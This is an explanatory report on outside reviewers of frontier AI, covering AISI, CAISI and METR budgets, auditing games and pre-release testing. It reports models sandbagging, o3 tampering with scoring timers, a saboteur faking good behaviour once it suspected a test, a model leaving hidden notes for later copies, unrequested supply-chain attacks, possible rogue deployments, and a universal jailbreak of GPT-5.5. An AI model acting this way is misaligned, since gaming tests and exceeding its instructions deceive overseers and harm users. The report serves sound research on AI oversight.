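The staff estimate for CAISI is based on Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. METR's $71 million is pledged future funding, not an annual budget like the other two figures.

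In October the British government said it would invest another £120 million in AISI, nearly two years of its present budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. American proposals have moved more slowly. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because House rules stopped the committee from going above $20 million.

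At METR's highest salary, $10 million would pay for about 20 people, with nothing left for computers, offices or other staff. The $20 million in the bill would pay for about 40.

The developers employ far more people. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The signatories outnumber METR's staff by about 37 to one and AISI's by more than six to one. Many of them may not train or test models, but many employees who do will not have signed.

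Computing power has grown much faster than the American centre's budget. Citing research by Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the industry now adds about six times as much capacity each quarter as it did two years ago, while Congress has not raised the centre's appropriation in that time. The capacity figure covers the whole industry, including companies that never train a frontier model.

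Reviewers need less computing power than developers, because testing a finished model takes far less than training it, but they still need a source for it. AISI promises its researchers "ample compute". METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them in return for helping to test their models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

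Outside reviewers have one advantage in scale because there are few firms to review. FINRA, the government-supervised body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, has a budget of $1.3 billion for more than 3,000 firms, or roughly $430,000 each. Thomas expects a similar body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members. CAISSI's $10 million would come to more than $800,000 for each of a dozen firms. A frontier developer is far harder to examine than a typical stockbroker, and CAISSI also evaluates foreign models. Still, a body of a few hundred specialists could cover the whole frontier industry in some depth, which would be impossible in finance.

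### The American centre's year

CAISSI's troubles in 2026 had more to do with the government it belongs to than with pay. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and didn't explain why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

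That month the government also blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on it.

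Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. By 8 November the centre had not resumed publishing and still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was also the centre's acting director. ABC News also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

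The events at CAISSI show dependence on the government, which can distort a reviewer's findings for or against the firms under review. Capture, as defined earlier, is a tilt towards those firms. An institute whose director can lose the job in four days has a reason to go easy on companies the administration likes and to be hard on those it dislikes. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he used to work.

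The remedies also conflict with each other. Public money frees a reviewer from depending on the companies it reviews, but makes it depend more on whoever controls that money. METR, which is funded mainly by philanthropy, avoids both kinds of dependence, though its donors could also change their minds.

The two risks can also combine. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that political control could lead the centre to alter or soften its findings out of deference to the technology industry. An administration that wants American AI companies to win would have its own reasons to do that, even if no company influenced the reviewers. Nobody in these accounts describes an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect one if the centre doesn't publish its findings.

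Some people think the new arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money by bringing it closer to the president. AISI's example gives this argument some support, because AISI is fairly close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI also has no regulatory powers of its own, but according to Transformer it has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

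The difference may lie in how each government treats its institute. AISI could keep publishing its research while its staff advised ministers, whereas CAISI lost two directors and its right to publish within four months. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish or reshape, but it would do less for the centre's independence unless Congress also protected its right to publish.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might ask for this because it sincerely wants a competent government reviewer or because it prefers a well-funded advisory body to a regulator that can say no, and the request doesn't show which.

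### Skill or access

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that reviewers are short of inside knowledge, which is harder to buy than skill. To judge the risk of a model, a regulator needs to know about its training data, how the developer used reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how it tested the model. Thomas described all this as "either proprietary or tacit knowledge held by insiders". More money and better-protected jobs would help most if reviewers were short of skill instead.

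Proprietary knowledge is secret, but a law or contract could require a company to share it with a reviewer. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and can't fully write down, so a reviewer could have every document the company owns and still lack it. For example, an engineer who has watched a hundred training runs may sense that something odd in the latest one is serious without being able to say why.

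Thomas therefore wants insiders to do much of the regulating. Developers would belong to a body like FINRA, which would write binding rules, and a government agency would have the final say. Their fees would fund the body, so it could pay market wages, and they would lend it research and safety staff to help write audit rules. He grants that the industry might capture such a body, but replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. In Europe, private bodies made up mostly of industry participants already write the technical standards for the AI Act.

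His proposal would narrow the expertise gap by relying on people whose employers have the most to lose from an adverse judgement. It also depends on his claim that much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, which he doesn't measure. If most of it is merely secret, reviewers could learn it without borrowing the developers' staff.

Around 2024, a METR staff member wrote that METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice, but that the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. Some useful work, such as commenting on a company's safety policy or placing one employee inside a company to observe, would have taken METR little labour. The staff member was responding to the suggestion that companies would gladly use outside evaluators if good enough ones existed. METR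 had an obvious interest in rejecting that suggestion, though its staff were also well placed to know what they had asked for and not received.

By August 2026 Barnes was describing a different bottleneck, a shortage of people to hire. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger. Governments, companies and even religious groups had been asking it for help. The available figures support her account. METR had about 30 staff in April and about 35 in the summer, and the $71 million it has since secured would pay 140 people for a year at its highest salary.

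Barnes was talking about how many qualified people there are, and Thomas about what outsiders can know at all, so both could be right. But Barnes's complaint depends on outsiders being able to do useful work once inside, and an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October began to test that. Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues.

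In November METR reported that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They had studied AI progress for years, and changed their minds because of what they learned inside the company. This suggests that they had lacked access more than skill, and that outsiders can pick up some tacit knowledge by working beside the people who have it.

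This is a single case, and METR is probably the most experienced evaluator of its kind. Anthropic also had some of the key findings redacted, so most readers have to trust METR's reading of them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

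Better access also takes more staff. Six people are about a sixth of METR. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each admitted a team of the same size, METR would need 24 people inside companies, more than two-thirds of its staff, and would have 11 left for everything else. The bottleneck may have shifted from access in 2024 to staff in 2026, because the companies have begun to let reviewers in.

A shortage of reviewers would delay releases only where the law required developers to wait for a review. Where review is voluntary, as it mostly is in Britain and the United States, the developer can release the model on schedule and the reviewer does a smaller review.

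## Experiments on whether outsiders can find hidden problems in a model

METR's team changed its mind about the pace of AI research after working inside Anthropic, but nobody can say what the team missed there, because there is no complete list of what there was to find. Auditing games avoid this problem. One group of researchers, the red team, builds a model with a flaw it knows about. Another group, the blue team, gets the model and a limited time to work out what is wrong with it. The experimenters can vary what the blue team may use and measure how much each kind of access helps.

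Some games also include harmless models. Without them, a blue team that called every model flawed would never be wrong, so the game couldn't show whether reviewers can tell flawed models from harmless ones.

### Searching by hand

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The red team gave a model the secret aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Three of the four blue teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but the game involved only one model and four teams, and it included no harmless models to test for false alarms. The same teams can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

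*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game from AISI. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. Developers and governments use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few safeguards.

The red team built five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, the blue team had to assign both sandbaggers a probability of 90% or more and the harmless models 50% or less, and give evidence that a referee found clear.

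In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and use probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside a model as it works. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models (train them a little further). It would show a model one correct solution to a test question and see whether its scores jumped.

| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
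|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who called all five harmless would have been right about three. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

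Some of this was due to a lack of time. When Taylor and colleagues went back knowing the answers, they found that one worked solution would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tests by 35 percentage points, which they think would have convinced the blue team. The team hadn't had time to set up training for that kind of test, and it never tried training Yew at all. Even with more time, it would probably still have raised some false alarms, because training also improved some of the harmless models.

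The probes clearly pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act, partly because harmless habits also set them off. The team couldn't tell the right evidence from noise. This was an expertise gap, even though the team's members were specialists in the subject and had generous access.

The game may have been harder than real life because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, and a flaw that arises by accident could be easier to notice. But a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist the training trick better than these models did. Taylor and colleagues also say that ten models, counting an easier practice round, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

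They advise developers to train a model briefly on correct examples before measuring its abilities. Such training always restored the sandbaggers' full performance, even when the blue team couldn't tell a sandbagger from an honest model that had learned something. A reviewer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was hiding anything, but she does need permission to train it.

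### How much access helps

Whether reviewers should have that kind of permission was already a live argument in 2024. Developers who let outsiders test their most advanced models mostly gave them black-box access, which allows only sending inputs and reading outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave several reasons why this was too little:

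- A model can receive so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that their usual tests don't trigger.
- Testers can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a harmful answer never appears, they don't know whether the model would have refused or a filter stepped in.
- A developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them and leave the cause alone.

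White-box access also lets an auditor work with the model's internal parameters. The auditor can then calculate which inputs are likely to break the model instead of guessing, and can fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues added a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These materials help an auditor choose better tests and trace problems to their source. To address concerns about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model. Several of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from better access. The paper reviews earlier research and does not measure how many more problems an auditor finds with greater access.

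*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs. It argues that outputs are evidence about the actual system because they come from what people will use, and that black-box testing works regardless of the system's internal workings. It leaves open when auditors need more access.

AuditBench was the largest attempt to answer that quantitatively. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, took an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and made 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. The researchers had an AI agent search for the behaviours because, unlike a person, it can start again without remembering the answer. The agent searched every model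 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 searches in total. After each search it made ten guesses, and the search counted as a success if one was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in about a third of searches. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second AI wrote a large and varied batch of prompts for the agent, sent them to the model and returned all the answers. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, made almost no difference on another group, and lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the remaining two. One of these tools, meant to push the model towards honesty, made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

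Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had suggested the opposite. An AI agent played the game that Marks and colleagues had set for human teams, and its success depended on a search engine for the training data and on interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internals. The two results are compatible. A secret aim that rarely shows in conversation may leave clearer traces in the training data, while a tendency to flatter everybody is obvious as soon as someone talks to the model.

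| Searcher | What it could use | Planted problems found |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's blue team (Taylor and colleagues) | Questions and internals | 1 of 2, and it accused all 3 harmless models |
| AISI's blue team | The same, plus training | 1 of 2, and it accused 2 of 3 harmless models |
| AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat | 35.5% of searches |
| The same agent | Chat, plus batches of prompts from a second AI | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the type of prompt |
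| The same agent | Chat, plus the honesty tool | 22.3% |
| AI agent (Anthropic) | Chat, internals and training data | 13% of searches |

The flaws differed from game to game, so only rows from the same experiment can be compared. AISI's two rows suggest that being allowed to train a model helps auditors a good deal, though both rows come from tests of a single sandbagging model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds some support, finding that light training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. Its tests were in controlled settings, and nobody has yet compared the method with other ways of auditing.

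On this evidence, Casper and colleagues were right that only querying a model misses a lot. But access to its internals hasn't reliably fixed that, because auditors still have to interpret what they see. Of the kinds of access Casper and colleagues asked for, outside-the-box access has been tested least. AISI's blue team and the AuditBench agent had no training records to read and no engineers to question.

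### Putting a level on the confidence

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to always state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing this. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are one way to do that.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
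| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware and sites at short notice; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

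An audit's level is supposed to limit what the auditor may conclude. An AAL-1 auditor might write that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, while an AAL-2 auditor might write that she repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release rules. SecureBio had four days with Astra, less than a typical AAL-1 audit takes. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. They call the cost figures loose estimates. If those figures are about right, the American centre's $10 million would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year.

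The levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one system but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. She might clear the flagship model while a riskier internal version runs with wider permissions, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. Auditing games can't measure these errors, because the blue team gets the right model by design.

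The lists of what each level would catch are informed judgement without measured detection rates, and AISI's game gives some reason for caution. In its first phase, the blue team had the complete models, which is more than AAL-2 promises, and still missed Cedar. AAL-2 auditors are also meant to look for sandbagging, but they would have months instead of 160 person-hours, as well as logs, incident records and interviews. If they do better, the reason will probably be the extra time and these additional sources, and no game has yet tested how much the sources help.

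### AI agents as auditors

METR and the government institutes can't hire enough people, so it matters whether AI agents could do some of the searching. The most favourable result is in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors and cites its audits as evidence that current models aren't sabotaging that work. To check the audits, its researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent then held about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the results.

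He got all five right, putting each saboteur above 97% and each harmless model below 50%. It seems unlikely that one person could do that in two hours without the agent.

The agent's own report, however, identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two and had nearly always flagged individual conversations correctly. But it lost those examples when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary and a set of averages, because all five models occasionally behaved strangely. Bowman found the examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A government reviewer who received only the summary would have cleared two saboteurs. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent would have succeeded without help if the harmless models had behaved as well as the ones Anthropic releases.

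Anthropic found that its investigator agent also tended to settle on an early theory and stick to it, and sometimes lost track during long investigations. Pooling the findings of many copies of the agent raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Another Anthropic agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to read.

In AuditBench, the agent often ignored useful tools, and it never used one of them in two-thirds of the searches where it was available. Giving the agent more to read could also make it perform worse. When it had summaries of another program's conversations with the model, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those searches it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. It then found some behaviours more often but missed others that it would normally have caught. In one case,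 the summaries described a model that grew more and more excited as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery. Human reviewers who start from a developer's account of its model could easily do the same, though AuditBench did not test this.

The agent in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even by 2025 standards, so its success rates probably understate what agents can do now. Liu and Yang (2026) tested a stronger agent, GPT-6 Astra, on much simpler targets in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained small statistical models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as treating a known risk factor as protective, and mixed these with eight clean ones. The agent could only ask the models for predictions. It made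 three attempts at each flawed model and found the flaw in 69 of 72, usually in about 15 minutes. The three attempts on each model always gave the same result, so in effect it found 23 of the 24 flaws.

The agent also reported a great deal else. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, about 11 per audit, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures were real quirks too small to matter, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24, but they knew which kinds of flaw to expect, whereas the agent didn't need to be told what to look for.

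Agents therefore do much of the searching and leave the checking to people. This would help METR more than an institute where no one can pick out the real problems on an agent's list. How much time this saves on a frontier model is unknown. A program can check a claim about a stroke model in moments, but checking a claim that a model secretly favours some country may take days.

### What the games leave out

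Researchers deliberately planted every flaw in these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrowly training a model to have one bad habit changes a small, recognisable part of it, while a problem that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out and harder to find. In that case, the detection rates could be too high. They could also be too low, as with AISI's sandbagging models, if the problems developers create by accident are less well hidden than those a red team designs.

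A real reviewer also doesn't know how many problems a model has, if any. Each AuditBench model had exactly one planted behaviour, and the agent could name ten possibilities. A reviewer who sent a developer ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would soon have trouble getting anybody to read them.

Few of the searchers were outsiders, either. Anthropic's staff ran or helped to run most of the experiments on language models described here, and the person who caught all three saboteurs normally audits the company's models. AISI is the only public reviewing body that ran one of these games, and its blue team lost. That comparison is unfair to AISI, because its models were built to fool the blue team while Anthropic's saboteurs did not try to hide. But Anthropic had an advantage that an outsider could not gain through skill. Its saboteurs misbehaved mainly when doing Anthropic's own work, and the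 researchers trained them on records of real internal use. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that such models should be hard to tell from harmless ones without that kind of data. However, the saboteurs also misbehaved in some unrelated coding tasks, which an outsider could have set.

Another example is an AuditBench model that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everybody else normally. An agent using ordinary chat rarely noticed this, because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. With one of the batch tools, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on the two versions that Sheshadri and colleagues describe.

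The largest omission is probably test recognition, where a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which frontier models could already tell that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. When an employee in a test scenario demanded an unauthorised release, one of Anthropic's saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing could win it more trust, and then refused. The researchers could detect this motive only because they could read the model's reasoning.

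Redwood Research argues that we shouldn't expect assessments to catch harmful aims in models that are good enough at evading detection. It suggests measuring the relevant abilities separately, such as how well a model notices a test and how much its written reasoning reveals, and using the results to decide how far to trust a clean assessment. This would be a sensible addition to any audit, but a model could also recognise these measurements as tests. Anthropic's researchers say they have not yet tried saboteurs that notice when they are being evaluated.

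## What outside testers were shown, and what developers did with their findings

In an auditing game, the blue team receives the model it is meant to audit, and no product launch depends on its answer. Outside testers of frontier models, however, have often had to work on an earlier version, for a few days or weeks, under a contract with the developer. Published accounts of these tests usually include how much time and access the testers had, and some also include who approved the text and what the developer did next.

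### Versions that the public never used

METR, then a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, ran its first tests of a frontier model before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI let the team try several early versions but not fine-tune them, and never gave it the version that went on sale, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The early versions were poor at tasks such as copying themselves to other computers. In GPT-4's system card, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged that the testers would have to examine and fine-tune the final version before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for that. The testers had signed a non-disclosure agreement that gave them no right to tell outsiders what they found, and METR has since asked people not to describe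 the work as an audit.

Two years later METR had 15 days with early versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret them, according to its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. METR found that o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which were longer than other public models could manage. METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer to record an impossibly short time.

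METR did not think these results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that outsiders who test a model only after training can give limited assurances. OpenAI published a summary of the results and METR's assessment, and released the model in April 2025. The summary mentions no change to o3 in response.

METR saw no sign in o3's answers that the model was hiding its abilities, but one of its concerns was that the answers might not reveal this. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' written reasoning, according to the company's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but its reasoning showed some awareness of being in a test in 52% of those samples, so someone who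 saw only the answers would have been more confident than the evidence allowed.

In May 2025, Apollo gave a blunter verdict on another company's model. After testing an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for deception, it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Among other things, the model had left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and it thought the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, attributed the behaviour to a fault in that checkpoint which it had since fixed, and released the finished model.

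Apollo told Anthropic not to deploy a model, which passed the hardest of the three tests for a reviewer. By Anthropic's account, Apollo was right about the version it tested. But the public had to rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the fix had worked.

Testing an early version can understate or overstate the risks of the released model. GPT-4's testers had a weaker model than the public got, while Apollo tested a model that behaved worse than the released version. Early testing gives the developer time to fix the problems testers find, but the fixes change the model, so someone has to test it again.

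### Reviewing the tests instead of the model

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and alter. The main danger was that someone would fine-tune it to give expert help with biological weapons or hacking, and OpenAI could not recall the model after release. OpenAI did this "malicious fine-tuning" itself to see how dangerous the model could become, and asked METR and other outsiders to criticise its method. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the big AI laboratories could have repeated the experiments.

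METR worked from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, and then met the researchers. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model. It limited METR to recommendations that would help draw out or measure dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered ways to reduce the danger.

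METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's ProtocolQA score could determine whether OpenAI treated it as highly dangerous. OpenAI added training examples that resembled the test and reran all its models on a corrected version because their scores on the old one were too high.

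OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's own tally is eight, possibly because METR judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed one of the urgent recommendations. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six suggestions for further tests. OpenAI's model card has a section on the recommendations the company did not adopt.

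The partly addressed recommendation asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. METR could therefore improve the measurements but could not see what result would have made OpenAI treat the model as too dangerous.

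METR's advice to OpenAI is still the clearest published example of outsiders improving a developer's safety work before a release. METR needed access to documents and researchers more than access to the model, and its advice was specific enough for readers to see which parts OpenAI had followed.

### Six hours to break the safeguards

AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. OpenAI planned to sell the model to the general public and rely on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests, except from users it had vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI's experts broke those safeguards in six hours. They found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards that works on many different requests.

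In its own account, OpenAI confirms how severe the attack was. AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a program that inserted the same trick into every exchange, and the trick worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI concluded that testers should have the same resources as the attackers they imitate, but added that testers with too large a budget could make an attack look more likely than it is.

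OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. AISI could not properly test that version. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans those who raise too many red flags.

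The outside testers' confirmation has some value, but it covers only jailbreaks already found and verified. AISI's jailbreak was also unknown until AISI looked for it. The institute had just shown that it had the skill to check the repair, but it lacked a usable final version and time to test it. AISI had refuted a claim about the old safeguards, but nobody had certified the new ones to the same standard.

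AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began to release it on 3 September 2026. It ran the tests in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked GPT-6 Astra for the attack, and the targets were outside its task. AISI published the figures on 28 September, according to The Next Web.

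Those figures show a sharp rise in how often the underlying model exceeded its instructions, but because the filters were off, they don't show how often Astra would do this for a customer. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities out of the general release, but the figures don't show whether AISI's test contributed to that decision.

### One report on four companies

The tests described so far mostly concerned one model on its way to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI internally, including models that the public could not yet buy. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI agents. The assessment covered the month from 16 February.

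METR asked whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but couldn't have made them highly robust against monitoring and security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months.

No company had the right to approve the public report, which was a new arrangement. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose. They saw a draft of the public report a week before publication and could comment on it. However, until a company had approved its material, it could leave the project without anyone announcing its departure.

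METR acknowledged that, under these terms, it seldom contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because it wanted to keep good relations with them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

METR had described in general terms an incentive to stay cordial with the companies that provide access, and here that incentive affected what the public could read. This is better evidence of developers' influence than the incentive alone, but it falls well short of showing capture, because METR stood by its conclusions and any careful reviewer drops claims she cannot defend. It would be useful to know whether METR also dropped equally weak claims that flattered the companies, but its summary doesn't cover this. The summary also mentions no changes that a company made in response to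 the findings.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic writes reports that argue, with evidence, that the risk from its models is low, and it has asked METR to review several of these reports. In the reviews it published in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument for it.

The first concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice a model reasoning towards bad ends, because Opus 4 might do some of that reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down. METR also said that it had accepted many of Anthropic's answers without verifying them, and that its method would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

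The next report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes about three weeks of work. Anthropic shared the full text, including five passages it had cut from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's two main objections were that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, and that it had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

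METR learned some things only because it could ask Anthropic questions. Anthropic told it privately that a test of the model's skill at covert sabotage had methodological faults, and that the true score was probably lower than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about that test, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its updated review. METR's overall verdict was still that the risk was very low but not negligible.

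The sharpest disagreement concerned a different danger, that Opus 4.6 might automate research and so speed up dangerous advances. Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy to measure this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

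- The most sceptical answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, most of whom then moved to the reassuring answer, but it didn't ask anyone who had given the reassuring answer to reconsider.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.
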